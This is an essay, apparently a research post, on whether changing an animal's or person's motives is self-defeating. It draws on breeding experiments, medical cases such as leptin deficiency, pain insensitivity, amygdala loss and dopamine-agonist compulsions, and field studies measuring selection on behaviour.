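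Selective breeding can change social motives just as much. In 1959 Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes in Siberia for their tolerance of people, and Lyudmila Trut continued the work. They usually allowed at most a fifth of the females and a twentieth of the males to breed. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of pups were what the breeders called "elite", meaning that they whimpered for attention and licked their keepers like dogs. By the 1990s more than 70 per cent were. Trut reported that the tame foxes also had slightly larger litters than the farm foxes they came from. However, the founders came from fur farms that had bred foxes in captivity for decades, so they were already partly domesticated when the experiment began.

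A single change to an animal's brain can produce a new attachment, as an experiment on voles showed. Male prairie voles usually form a lasting bond with a mate, while male meadow voles mate with several females and don't stay with them. Prairie voles have more receptors for the hormone vasopressin in a part of the forebrain involved in reward. In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues used a virus to carry the prairie vole's receptor gene into the same part of the brain in male meadow voles. After a day with a female, the treated males spent much more time huddled against her than against a stranger, while untreated males did not.

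This was a single large step in an adult animal, so it resembles the changes Koene had in mind more closely than the fox breeding does. The change went smoothly, perhaps because the meadow vole already had the rest of the machinery for recognising and enjoying a familiar companion. But the researchers tested the males for hours rather than a whole breeding season. In a meadow, a bonded male might lose matings to rivals that didn't stay with one female, and his new motive would then be self-defeating in the sense that he would leave fewer descendants.

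### Does a path from our ancestors prove that change is safe?

In the Lifeboat Foundation essay, Koene notes that our ancestors had different drives from ours. He infers that a lineage can survive changes to its reward system, and he sees no reason to think that such changes end with us.

The mice and foxes directly support the first part of this argument. Breeders gave each population very different motives within a few decades, and every generation along the way was healthy enough to produce the next. The two vole species show that closely related animals can thrive in the wild with opposite social motives. Significant changes to an animal's motives are therefore not always fatal.

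But a long path does not show that the fitness landscape is flat, because the peak may have moved. Take the bell-shaped fitness curve at its narrowest, with a width of one standard deviation. Suppose the environment changes so slowly that the population's average stays within 0.1 standard deviations of the best value. An animal at that average loses at most 0.5 per cent of maximum fitness. After thousands of generations, the best value may have moved five standard deviations, and the population with it. An animal that suddenly acquired the old motives would then have about four millionths of maximum fitness. Koene's history is therefore what one would expect even with a steep, narrow peak, provided that the peak moved slowly enough for selection to keep up.

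When selection changes a motive, other traits change too. Mice bred for running gained endurance along with the urge to run. A bear that eats huge amounts in autumn can store the fat and live on it through the winter, but a person who acquired the bear's appetite without its metabolism would probably become ill. Selection gives the body generations to adapt to a new motive, while a surgeon who changed one drive in a single operation would have to make sure that the body could support it immediately.

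A population can also survive death rates that no patient would accept. If a female mouse bears ten young, her line holds steady when two of them live to breed. A new motive that led to the deaths of eight in every ten young could therefore still spread if the old motive led to slightly more. The change would look safe to anyone who studied only the living members of the surviving line.

For someone considering brain modification, the engineered mice and the treated voles are therefore more informative than the ancestral argument, because their large changes happened within one individual or one generation, without slow adaptation. The animals with raised dopamine or a new attachment survived, but the dopamine-deficient mice died. There are far too few of these cases, chosen for too many different reasons, to estimate how often a random change of this size would kill.

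### Deaths that a cage prevents

Laboratory animals are fed, kept warm and protected from predators, so some motives that would be fatal in the wild look harmless in the lab. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that reproduces in cats, also infects rats. In 2000 Manuel Berdoy and colleagues put rats in outdoor pens where one corner smelled of cats, and found that infected rats had lost much of their normal aversion to the smell, and some preferred it. The infected rats were otherwise healthy and behaved normally. They might have lived as long as other rats in a cage, but losing this fear would probably get many of them killed near cats.

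The gap can be large even without predators. In 2000 Shawn Meagher, Dustin Penn and Wayne Potts compared the offspring of brother–sister matings with ordinary wild house mice. In laboratory cages, inbreeding had little effect on male reproduction and none on how long males lived. In large enclosures, where males had to fight for territory, the inbred males fathered only a fifth as many surviving young as the others. The study concerned inbreeding, not motivation, but it shows that large differences in reproductive success can go undetected in cages.

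Researchers could run the same kind of test on Garland's mice and Peciña's mice. They would release equal numbers of altered and ordinary animals into large enclosures, some with scarce food or a risk of predators, and use genetic tests to count each group's descendants. If the altered animals left about as many descendants as the ordinary ones in most enclosures, the range of motives compatible with survival would be wide outside the cage too. If they died out within a few generations, that range would be much narrower than laboratory results suggest.

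## People whose motivation was changed by genes, illness, drugs or surgery

Unlike mice, human patients can explain what they were trying to do, so medical cases are better evidence than animal experiments on whether a changed motive defeats a person's own aims as well as their survival or reproduction. Patients also live in ordinary surroundings, with traffic, casinos and other people, rather than in cages. But illnesses and mutations rarely alter one motive alone, so a patient may die of something that has little to do with what they want.

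### Hunger that food does not satisfy

Fat cells release more of the hormone leptin as they store more fat. When leptin falls, the brain increases hunger and shuts down reproduction, which is useful in a famine. A few children inherit two faulty copies of the gene for leptin or for its receptor. However fat they become, their brains respond as if they were starving. They demand food from the first months of life, even at night, and without treatment puberty comes late or not at all.

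In *High morbidity and mortality in children with untreated congenital deficiency of leptin* (2023), Saeed, Khanam and colleagues studied 145 severely obese children in Pakistan. Of the 92 who lacked leptin, 26 per cent had died, as had 9 per cent of the 32 with a faulty leptin receptor. Most of these deaths were from chest infections such as pneumonia or from severe diarrhoea. Leptin also supports the immune system, so hunger was probably not the main cause. The other 21 children had a fault in MC4R, a receptor that acts later in the same appetite pathway. Severe hunger affected 61 per cent of them, but none had died. If they had died at the same rate as the children without leptin, the chance of no deaths among the 21 would have been about 2 in 1,000. At the lower rate of the children with a faulty leptin receptor, it would have been about 1 in 7, so that comparison is much weaker evidence.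 The MC4R group's hunger also began later and was less intense.

Injections of metreleptin, a manufactured form of leptin, reverse most of the damage. Saeed and colleagues note that families in Pakistan cannot get the drug. *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency* describes two women in their twenties with body mass indexes of 59 and 60, about twice the threshold for obesity. After a year of treatment, their indexes had fallen to 38 and 48, and both women were menstruating again.

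In 2007 Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues scanned the brains of two young patients who lacked the hormone leptin. Before treatment, a reward area was more active when the patients saw pictures of foods they liked more, whether or not they had just eaten. After a week of leptin, this happened only when they were hungry, as in other people.

Prader–Willi syndrome affects roughly one baby in 15,000 to 20,000. It results from the loss of certain genes on the father's copy of chromosome 15, which seems to disrupt the hypothalamus, so that a meal barely reduces hunger. Families lock their kitchens to limit how much the person eats. *Suicidality and Self-Harming Behaviors in Patients with Prader-Willi Syndrome (PWS)* cites an estimate from one British region that about 3 per cent of people with the syndrome die each year, compared with 1 per cent of the general population. It also gives a mean age at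 reported death of 29.5, but this is not a life expectancy because it excludes people who are still alive.

Respiratory failure is the most common cause of death in people with Prader-Willi syndrome. But according to *The burden of illness in Prader-Willi syndrome*, accidents, choking and gut damage, probably linked to the search for food, contributed to about a third of 486 deaths in the United States and to half of the deaths of people under 18. Some people choked because they were eating fast to avoid being caught. These deaths are the best human examples of an altered motive that kills. Very few people with the syndrome have children, but that is mostly because it also prevents normal sexual development. Many adults with the syndrome would like to live on their own, but their hunger makes that dangerous.

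### Refusing food

People with anorexia nervosa restrict what they eat until they are dangerously thin, usually because they are afraid of gaining weight. Many still feel hungry, so the illness is not simply a loss of appetite. Researchers disagree about its mechanism. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa*, combined 22 studies and found that patients died at 5.06 times the rate of other people of the same age and sex. Suicide accounted for 21 per cent of deaths and heart problems for 19 per cent, so starvation does not explain all the excess deaths.

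Most patients are young, and few young people die, so even with a mortality ratio of five, most patients survive. Lai and colleagues quote an earlier estimate of 5.1 deaths per 1,000 patients a year, or about 5 in 100 over ten years. That may be too high for people with anorexia in general, because most of the studies drew their patients from specialist clinics.

Menstruation often stops during anorexia, though many women have children after they recover. In 2013 Robert Power and colleagues used Swedish records on 2.3 million people and found that patients with anorexia, and those who misused drugs or alcohol, had fewer children than the general population. A patient's view of how the illness affected her own aims may change after she recovers. While ill, she may want to be thin more than anything else, and succeed, but later she may say she lost years of her life to it.

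### Little pain and no pain

Some people inherit mutations in SCN9A, the gene for a channel that pain nerves need in order to fire. In 2006 James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and colleagues described six children with such mutations from three families in northern Pakistan. None had ever felt pain. All had bitten and injured their lips or tongues when they were small, two had lost the front third of the tongue, and most had had fractures or bone infections. The research began with another boy, who performed in the street by pushing knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died at about 14 after jumping off a roof.

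In one form of congenital insensitivity to pain, patients also cannot sweat. About a fifth of these children die of overheating by the age of three, so their deaths are weak evidence of how much pain helps people survive.

A woman in Scotland had a much better life with very little pain. When she was 66, doctors noticed that she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a normally painful hand operation. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, traced this to two genetic changes. An enzyme called FAAH breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The woman has a common variant that makes the enzyme less active and a rare deletion nearby, in a stretch of DNA the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than the comparison group's.

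She had often smelled her flesh burning before she noticed the injury, and one of her hips had worn out without hurting. She scored 0 out of 21 on an anxiety questionnaire and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She was fit, active and cheerful, had a son and a daughter, and complained mainly of forgetting words and mislaying her keys. She had done well by all three measures of self-defeat.

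Her pain system may have protected her because it still worked a little. She rated her pain at 1 out of 10 after a hip replacement, and tests found that her sensitivity to heat was reduced but not absent. The children with SCN9A mutations felt no pain at all. Her unusually fast wound healing and access to good hospitals may also have helped. Her life shows that a person can survive and bring up children without a normal amount of pain and anxiety, but a single case cannot show how risky her condition is.

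### A woman without fear

A patient known as S.M. has Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that destroyed both of her amygdalae. These small structures deep in the brain help people detect and respond to threats. *The Amygdala and Politics* reports that she has a profound absence of fear but that her happiness and anger are largely intact. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to a pet shop that sold snakes and spiders, walked her through a haunted house and showed her frightening films. She had told them she hated snakes, but she held one and kept asking to touch the more dangerous ones.

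By her forties, S.M. had three sons, but she had also been threatened with a knife and with a gun, and had nearly died in an attack at home. Her lack of fear probably contributed, since people with damage to both amygdalae judge strangers to be more approachable and trustworthy than other people do, according to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*. But she lived in a poor area with a lot of violent crime, where cautious people get attacked too.

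People with the same damage can live quieter lives. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* includes 40-year-old twin sisters with Urbach–Wiethe disease. Neither had a psychiatric disorder, and one had been pregnant. *Memory and Self* also mentions wide variation among patients with this disease.

Part of the explanation may be that the brain has more than one way of producing fear. In 2013 Feinstein's group asked S.M. and the twins to inhale air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation, and all three panicked. The amygdala is therefore not necessary for every kind of fear, and a person who loses it still has a defence against suffocation, which kills within minutes.

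### Wanting that losses do not restrain

In Parkinson's disease, the brain's dopamine cells die. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. In a healthy brain, dopamine dips briefly when an expected reward doesn't arrive, which helps the person learn to stop the behaviour. Agonists keep stimulating the receptors during the dip, which may be why losses have less effect on patients who take them. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues found that patients on dopamine medication learned better from good outcomes, and worse from bad ones, than patients who had stopped taking it.

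In the DOMINION study, published by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues in 2010, researchers interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada and found that 13.6 per cent had at least one of four compulsions: gambling, buying, sex or binge eating. MDedge reported from a conference that the figure was 17 per cent among patients taking an agonist and 7 per cent among the others. A manufacturer supported the study, but NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* points out that the researchers picked patients at random from scheduled clinic visits, which is much better than collecting cases that had already caused concern.

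A single interview misses compulsions that come and go. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2018) followed French patients for several years. About 46 per cent of those who had no compulsion at the start developed one within five years, including 52 per cent of those who had ever taken an agonist and 12 per cent of the rest. The compulsions gradually faded after patients stopped taking the drug.

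Only some of these urges are ruinous. *True vignettes* includes a woman who became fascinated by vacuum cleaners while taking an agonist, bought several, and still looked at them whenever she went to a department store. Other patients have lost their savings or their marriages. Most people with Parkinson's disease are past the age of having children, and there is little sign that the compulsions themselves shorten life. They do harm what the patients care about, and many patients recognise this harm.

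*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the nearest human equivalent of the rats that stimulated their own brains, a 48-year-old woman. Surgeons had placed an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain, and she found that it also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. At the worst times she used the stimulator all day, neglected her family and stopped washing, and the finger that turned the dial developed an ulcer. She asked for someone to limit her access to the device, but soon demanded it back.

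That request is strong evidence that her behaviour defeated her own aims, because she judged it to be bad and could not stop. It did not kill her during the two or more years that the report covers. Surgeons have since put electrodes into the brains of well over 100,000 people, and published cases like hers are very rare. However, most of those electrodes are in other parts of the brain, and most patients have limited control over the settings.

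Opioid dependence kills far more people. Opioids such as heroin act on receptors for the body's own painkillers, and people who use them repeatedly come to need them to avoid withdrawal as well as to feel pleasure. *Mortality and Causes of Death among Individuals* compares Austrians in treatment for opioid dependence with the general population. The patients' age-adjusted death rate was 5.03 times as high (3.86 times for men and 7.06 for women). Men in treatment were about 70 times as likely as other men to die of poisoning by drugs or medicines, but only 1.2 times as likely to die of cardiovascular disease.

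Overdoses kill mainly because opioids suppress breathing, and people who buy heroin illegally seldom know how strong it is. Craving leads them to take the risk, but how great it is depends heavily on the supply. In 2017 Luis Sordo and colleagues combined studies of people treated with methadone, itself an opioid. About 11 in 1,000 died per year while in treatment, compared with 36 in 1,000 while out of it. Some of this gap may be because people with more stable lives stay in treatment longer. Still, it suggests that a steady, measured supply can prevent many of the deaths even though patients remain dependent.

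### Drugs that weaken a craving

Some people take semaglutide to reduce their appetite. The drug imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, but it lasts for days instead of minutes, and it works partly by acting on the brain. In the SELECT trial, which Michael Lincoff and colleagues published in 2023, 17,604 people took weekly injections of either semaglutide or a placebo. They were at least 45, had cardiovascular disease and were overweight or obese, but did not have diabetes. Over an average of 40 months, the death rate was about a fifth lower in the semaglutide group (4.3 per cent) than in the placebo group (5.2 per cent).

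The trial tested its outcomes in a fixed order, and cardiovascular death, which came before total deaths, narrowly missed significance. The fall in total deaths is therefore less firmly established than the fall in heart attacks and strokes. Eating less may not explain the whole fall in deaths, since a later analysis of the same trial found that the benefit to the heart depended only partly on losing fat. About 17 per cent of the semaglutide group stopped taking the drug because of side effects, twice as many as on placebo. SELECT has little bearing on reproduction because of the participants' age.

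A lasting reduction in one of the most basic human drives did not make people waste away, which matters for the narrow-range claim. Participants lost about 9 per cent of their weight, and then it levelled off, probably because appetite grows as the body loses fat, until it balances the effect of the drug. People who stop taking semaglutide usually regain much of the weight.

Many patients taking these drugs also said they had lost interest in alcohol. In the first large trial to test this, exenatide, an older drug of the same type, did not significantly reduce heavy drinking among patients overall, according to *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes*. Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, then gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 people for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide had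 weaker cravings and drank less on the days they drank, but drank on as many days as before.

A longer trial, *Once weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026), had a clearer result. Its 108 participants had obesity and a drinking problem and wanted help. All received cognitive behavioural therapy along with either semaglutide or placebo. After 26 weeks, the share of days on which they drank heavily had fallen by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo, according to MIMS's *Semaglutide may be beneficial to individuals with alcohol use disorder, obesity*. Therapy, attention and the decision to seek help may account for more of the improvement than the drug. NIH's *GLP-1 plus therapy can reduce heavy drinking* lists the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the company that makes semaglutide, among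 the funders.

Singh and Das (2026), in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, also discuss a trial in which semaglutide tablets reduced heavy drinking days and everyday craving. The tablets did not reduce the trial's main outcome, which was the craving people felt when researchers showed them reminders of alcohol. Singh and Das describe the drug as limiting heavy drinking rather than stopping drinking altogether. They say that nausea might explain part of the effect, and that no trial has shown that the effect lasts after treatment ends.

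There is much less evidence for other cravings. Dulaglutide, another drug of this type, did not help smokers quit in a trial of 255 people. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* notes that most human studies have looked at alcohol and nicotine, and that trials with other addictive drugs are still running. Depression scores did not rise in large trials of semaglutide for weight loss, though some people worry that a drug that can weaken several cravings might dull every pleasure.

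### A shifted level or a lost response

These cases differ in how the motive changed as well as in which motive it was. A simple formula separates two kinds of change:

strength of motive = b + g × need.

Here b is the level of the motive when there is no need, and g is how much it rises with each unit of need. Suppose hunger runs from 0 to 10, with b = 2 and g = 1. Someone who has just eaten has a hunger of 2, and someone who is 6 units short of energy has a hunger of 8. A drug that lowers b to 0 reduces these to 0 and 6, so the person eats less but still looks for food when they need it. If g falls to 0 and b rises to 8, hunger is 8 before and after every meal.

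Semaglutide resembles the first change, while untreated leptin deficiency and Prader–Willi syndrome resemble the second. The children with SCN9A mutations had lost g for pain, so a burn felt no different from a touch. When a gambler takes a dopamine agonist, losses weaken the urge to bet less than they otherwise would. Portenoy's patient controlled the pleasure from her electrode with a dial, and that pleasure did not depend on what was happening to her family or her finger. The Scottish woman seems to have kept a small response to injury, and she did far better than the children who had none.

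Lost responsiveness is common among the harmful cases, but it is not always fatal. S.M. hardly responded to threats from outside her body, yet she lived long enough to bring up three children. Anorexia and opioid dependence do not fit this pattern well. In anorexia, a goal overrides hunger, and much of the danger in opioid dependence comes from the drug's effect on breathing.

A change of level can be harmful too. Singh and Das warn that semaglutide could make malnutrition worse in heavy drinkers who already eat badly. The loss of appetite that helps people with fat to spare is dangerous for people without it. A large enough change of level also destroys responsiveness, because feelings have limits. If b rises to 10 on the hunger scale, an empty stomach cannot make the person any hungrier.

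The comparison is also biased towards changes of level. Semaglutide went through years of testing, and doctors give it to people who are likely to benefit, while mutations occur whether or not they help. A fair test would compare a random change in level with a random change in responsiveness of similar size, which nobody has done in people.

### Raising the normal level of mood

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the philosopher David Pearce proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering. He would raise the normal level of mood so far that an ordinary bad day would feel better than the best days do now. Good and bad events would still move mood up and down, because he accepts that uniformly blissful people would stop responding to the world. In terms of the formula, he would raise b and keep g. He sees naturally cheerful people, and genes such as FAAH, as signs that this is possible.

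Tomasik argues that adding a constant to every reward need not change a learner's choices. This gives Pearce some support, but the argument assumes that feelings have no ceiling. Suppose mood runs from −10 to 10 and a person can notice a change of 0.5. If Pearce's treatment squeezed all of their moods into the range from 5 to 10, every change would shrink to a quarter of its size. A quarrel that used to lower their mood by 1.6 would now lower it by 0.4, which is too little for them to notice. To prevent this, Pearce would need to raise the ceiling or make people more sensitive to small differences.

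Even if people could tell exactly what was wrong from a slightly less wonderful feeling, they might not act on it. Paul Brand's patients understood their sensors' warnings and ignored them anyway. Someone with a lump in their breast who felt superb, only slightly less so than last month, might put off seeing a doctor. If unpleasantness itself is what makes people stop what they are doing and deal with a problem, pleasant feelings can't fully replace it, however they are arranged.

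Pearce can reply that misery is often a poor motivator. Depressed people tend to do less, while people with a naturally high mood are often energetic and ambitious. This reply is good for everyday life, where few decisions need an urgent warning, but weak for sudden dangers such as a hot stove. It also covers only the range of moods that people already have. Mania suggests that moods outside that range may be risky, because a manic person can stay elated while their money runs out and their friends leave.

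Existing drugs do not change the level of mood alone, either. In 2023 Christelle Langley, Barbara Sahakian and colleagues gave 66 healthy volunteers either escitalopram, a common antidepressant, or a placebo for at least three weeks. Those on escitalopram became less sensitive to reward and punishment in a learning task. Pearce's proposal might still work in small steps, if researchers checked after each one that people still reacted to losses and went to the doctor when ill. His goal is coherent, but no known treatment would raise mood that much and leave responsiveness intact.

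### The people whom doctors never meet

Doctors mostly see people with unusual motives when something has gone wrong. Suppose 1,000 people have an exceptionally strong drive, and it harms 50 of them. If doctors see 40 of those 50 and only 5 of the other 950, then 89 per cent of the people they see with the drive will have been harmed by it, compared with 5 per cent of everyone who has it. Someone who read only the case reports would greatly overestimate how often the drive causes harm.

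Doctors did not recognise the Scottish woman's condition until she was 66, despite a lifetime of painless injuries, so Habib and colleagues expect that others like her exist. They also found a similar deletion in one of the 2,504 people in an international genetic database. If it were equally common in Britain, and about a quarter of the people with it also inherited the common variant that she has, about 7,000 people there would have both. One carrier is far too few for a reliable estimate, and the two deletions may not have the same effect, but the calculation illustrates how many such people there could be without anyone knowing.

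Research on drug users has the same problem. The English cohort in *National record linkage study of mortality for a large cohort* contains 198,247 opioid users, all identified through drug treatment or the criminal justice system, so it leaves out anyone who used opioids and avoided both. In the early 1970s the sociologist Lee Robins studied a less selected group, American soldiers returning from Vietnam. About a fifth had become dependent on heroin or other opioids there. Of these, only about 5 per cent became dependent again within ten months of coming home, and about 12 per cent within three years, a level of recovery that clinics at home rarely saw. The soldiers had left behind both the place where the drug was cheap and the war that made it attractive.

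Researchers can reduce this bias by testing a general population for a faulty gene and then checking what problems its carriers have. In 2021 Kaitlin Wade, Stephen O'Rahilly and colleagues tested 5,724 people from a general study of children born around Bristol, rather than patients from an obesity clinic. About one in 340 had a single faulty copy of MC4R, and at 18 these people weighed on average nearly 18 kilograms more than the others.

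The worst outcomes can also be missed, because people who die early may never be diagnosed. *Adaptive Responses in Severe Acute Malnutrition* describes a family in which children who probably lacked leptin had about 25 times their relatives' odds of dying. Researchers had to infer the condition from the family tree. A doctor who saw only the surviving children would have greatly underestimated its danger.

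## How much people and animals differ, and what selection does to the differences

One of Koene's objections to the narrow-range hypothesis is that individuals behave differently, yet most appear to function and survive. Medical cases can't test this objection, because it concerns ordinary differences between healthy people, such as how timid, sociable or ambitious they are. Biologists have a standard way to measure how much such differences affect survival and reproduction.

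### How to measure selection on a trait

Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold set out the method in 1983. A researcher measures a trait in many individuals and rescales it so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The researcher then records each individual's survival or number of offspring, divides it by the population average, and fits the curve

relative fitness = a + βz + (γ/2)z².

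Here z is the rescaled trait and β is the slope. If β is 0.1, an animal one standard deviation above the average leaves about 10 per cent more offspring than an average one. The curvature, γ, is negative if the fitness curve bends downwards, as it does under stabilising selection, and positive under disruptive selection, where both extremes do better than the middle. A negative γ does not prove that there is a peak, since a curve that rises and then levels off also bends downwards.

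We can use the bell-shaped fitness curve again to work out what γ should be on peaks of different widths. The curve is w = exp(−(z − θ)² / 2ω²), with its peak at θ and a width of ω. If the population's average is exactly θ and ω is one standard deviation of the trait, an individual two standard deviations from θ has exp(−2), or 14 per cent, of the maximum fitness. If ω is three standard deviations, the same individual has exp(−4/18), or 80 per cent.

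Selection on such a curve makes the population less varied. The trait starts with a variance of 1, and if each animal then counts in proportion to its fitness, the variance falls to ω²/(ω² + 1). For a population centred on θ, γ equals this change in variance:

γ = ω²/(ω² + 1) − 1 = −1/(ω² + 1).

| Width of peak (ω) | Fitness two standard deviations from the best value | Curvature (γ) |
|---|---|---|
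| 1 | 14% | −0.5 |
| 3 | 80% | −0.1 |
| 8 | 97% | −0.015 |

If human motives were as finely balanced as Koene suggests, measurements of them should give values near −0.5.

### Few sharp peaks in the wild

Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues (2001), in *The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations*, collected more than 2,500 estimates of selection from 63 field studies of 62 species. They found that stabilising selection was no more common than disruptive selection. Kingsolver and Diamond (2011), in *Phenotypic Selection in Natural Populations*, added later studies, giving 1,250 estimates of γ. For most kinds of trait, the estimates were spread evenly on both sides of zero. Body size was the main exception, with 66 per cent of estimates negative and a median of −0.04. Many papers had miscalculated γ as half its true value, but doubling the figures did not change the overall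 pattern.

Only six of the 1,250 estimates concerned behaviour, which is far too few to rely on. Their median was −0.09, which would mean a peak about three standard deviations wide if the populations were centred on it.

Studies could miss a sharp peak if the population's average were far from it. With ω = 1, the curvature is zero when the average is 1.4 standard deviations from θ, and positive further out. But at that distance the slope β would be about 0.7, and the typical slope in Kingsolver and Diamond's data was only 0.08 for survival and 0.19 for fecundity. So most of these populations were probably not near sharp peaks in the traits researchers measured.

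Gentle peaks are much harder to rule out than sharp ones. If half the animals survive, a study needs roughly 1,600 animals to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a γ of −0.1, but only about 60 to detect −0.5. Many field studies follow only one or two hundred.

*Solving the Paradox of Stasis* (Haller 2013) describes how Haller and Andrew Hendry tested the method on simulated populations that were always under stabilising selection. They surveyed these populations as a field biologist would and ran more than 2.7 billion regressions on the results. The regressions seldom detected any curvature. Haller gives several reasons besides small samples. The population average moves around the peak, so one survey may find a slope in one direction and the next a slope in the other. Luck and selection on other traits hide the pattern. Competition can also flatten the peak, because individuals of the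 most common type face the most competition, while rare types have food to themselves. When Haller and Hendry added this kind of competition, the regressions that found any curvature usually indicated disruptive selection, although the underlying peak was still there.

Well-adapted populations also contain few extreme individuals, which can make γ small even when the fitness peak is narrow. If a drive has a standard deviation of 10 points and the peak is also 10 points wide, γ is −0.5. If selection then reduces the standard deviation to 3 points, γ becomes about −0.08, even though the peak has not changed and a move of 20 points would be just as harmful as before.

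### Selection in people

Sanjak, Sidorenko and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans*, compared traits with the number of children in 217,728 women and 158,638 men from UK Biobank, a British health study. The sample was large enough to detect even very gentle peaks. Counting each trait separately for women and men, 47 of the 64 curvatures were negative, 26 of them statistically significant. The median was −0.0059.

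They also converted the middle half of their estimates into widths, which ranged from about 5 to 13 standard deviations, with a typical value of about 8. On peaks this wide, the number of children falls gradually with distance from the best value. A person three standard deviations away would have about 7 per cent fewer children than someone at the peak if the width were typical, and about 15 per cent fewer on the narrowest peak in that range.

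Most of the traits were physical, such as height and blood pressure, but the list also included scores for neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress) and intelligence. Many of the traits are correlated, and when Sanjak and colleagues analysed several at once, the evidence for curvature became much weaker. The study is better evidence about the general strength of selection in modern Britain than about any particular drive.

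The best evidence of a peak for personality comes from a small study in rural Senegal, where families are large. In 2010 Alexandra Alvergne, Markus Jokela and Virpi Lummaa found that women who scored higher on neuroticism had more children, but in poorer families their children were less well nourished. When the researchers combined the number of children with the children's condition, women with intermediate neuroticism did best. Women with higher and lower scores were also raising families in the same villages, so reproductive success seems to decline gradually away from the peak rather than collapse.

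### Bold animals and shy ones

Animals of the same species also differ in temperament. Some approach new objects faster, explore further or fight more than others, and they tend to do so again when researchers retest them. Theorists have long expected bold animals to breed more and die sooner. Smith and Blumstein (2008) combined the early studies in *Fitness consequences of personality* and found this pattern, with the gain in reproduction clearest in males.

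Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä (2020), in *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival*, obtained the original data from many studies and analysed them again. They wanted to separate lasting differences between animals from changes in one animal's mood. If R is the share of the variation in a test that reflects lasting differences, then

measured correlation with survival = true correlation × √R.

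With R = 0.36, a true correlation of 0.25 looks like 0.15 in a study that tests each animal once.

In a preprint covering 24 species, Moiron and colleagues found no overall sign that riskier animals died sooner. The average correlation between risky behaviour and survival was 0.07, which was not clearly different from zero. In the wild it was 0.16, meaning that riskier animals tended to survive better. If half of all the animals survived, that would mean roughly 55 per cent survival in the bolder half and 45 per cent in the shyer half. In the laboratory there was no clear relationship.

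Moiron and colleagues say that their results are not comparable with Smith and Blumstein's because Smith and Blumstein did not separate lasting differences from temporary ones. That cannot explain why the two reviews differ in the direction of the effect, since multiplying by √R never makes a positive correlation negative. A more likely reason is that they drew on different studies. Moiron and colleagues also pooled boldness with exploration, activity and aggression, and Smith and Blumstein had found that exploratory animals lived longer.

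According to the preprint, behaviour explained only 4.4 per cent of the variation in survival, whatever the direction of the effect. But a correlation of this kind can miss a peak in survival at intermediate levels of boldness. If the boldest and the shyest animals both died young, the two effects would cancel out, giving a correlation of zero.

The few studies that looked for a curved relationship between behaviour and survival disagree. *Personality variation in a marine snail and heterogeneous selection in natural populations* reports that snails with an intermediate tendency to explore survived best at one site with many predators, but selection looked weaker around islands with fewer predators. According to *Fitness, risk taking, and spatial behavior covary with boldness*, eastern chipmunks at both behavioural extremes outlived those in between. The paper's own experiment, on voles in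 enclosures that kept out ground predators, found no difference in survival between bold and shy animals.

Hunting seems to make risk-taking more dangerous. *Harvest and natural predation shape selection for behavioural predictability* followed male wild turkeys in a hunted population and found that males that stayed closer to risky places were less likely to survive. Mathot, Arteaga-Torres and Wijmenga (2022), in *Individual risk-taking behaviour in black-capped chickadees*, found no link between annual survival and how soon a bird resumed feeding after a disturbance.

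These results support Koene's objection for ordinary variation. An animal's temperament usually has a modest effect on how long it lives, and the best temperament in one place is often not the best in another.

### Why the differences do not disappear

If selection favours one level of a drive, it should gradually remove genetic differences in that drive. Yet twin studies attribute about 40 per cent of the variation in human personality to genes. Biologists have four main explanations, and some are compatible with fitness falling sharply on either side of the favoured level.

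The first is that mutation replaces the variation as fast as selection removes it. In 1984 Michael Turelli derived an approximation for the balance between them:

heritable variance = 4U(ω² + E).

U is the combined mutation rate of all the genes that affect the trait, and E is the part of the trait's variance that comes from the environment. Suppose the total variance is 1, of which 0.4 is heritable, and one in 100,000 copies of each gene mutates per generation. On a peak with ω = 8, mutations in about 150 genes would be enough to maintain the variation. On a peak with ω = 1, it would take about 6,000 genes, or nearly a third of all human genes. Even this is not impossible, because so many genes are active in the brain. The formula also leaves out the other effects of these genes, which would strengthen selection against the mutations. Large heritable differences are therefore only weak evidence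 that the peak is broad.

A second explanation is that the best temperament keeps changing. In 2004 Niels Dingemanse and colleagues reported on great tits from a Dutch wood, some of which explore a new room quickly and others slowly. In years with few beech nuts, fast-exploring females and slow-exploring males were more likely to survive. When nuts were plentiful, the pattern reversed in both sexes. The researchers suggest that females that compete hard for food do better when it is scarce, while after a good winter more males are alive to fight over territories.

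In 2021 Alexia Mouchet and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, with more than 3,500 great tits from five European populations. In the average population and year, exploration made no difference to survival. Selection varied more from place to place than from year to year. According to Georgia Tech, James Stroud and colleagues found that selection in lizards also changed over time, constantly favouring different traits, but the changes cancelled out in the long run.

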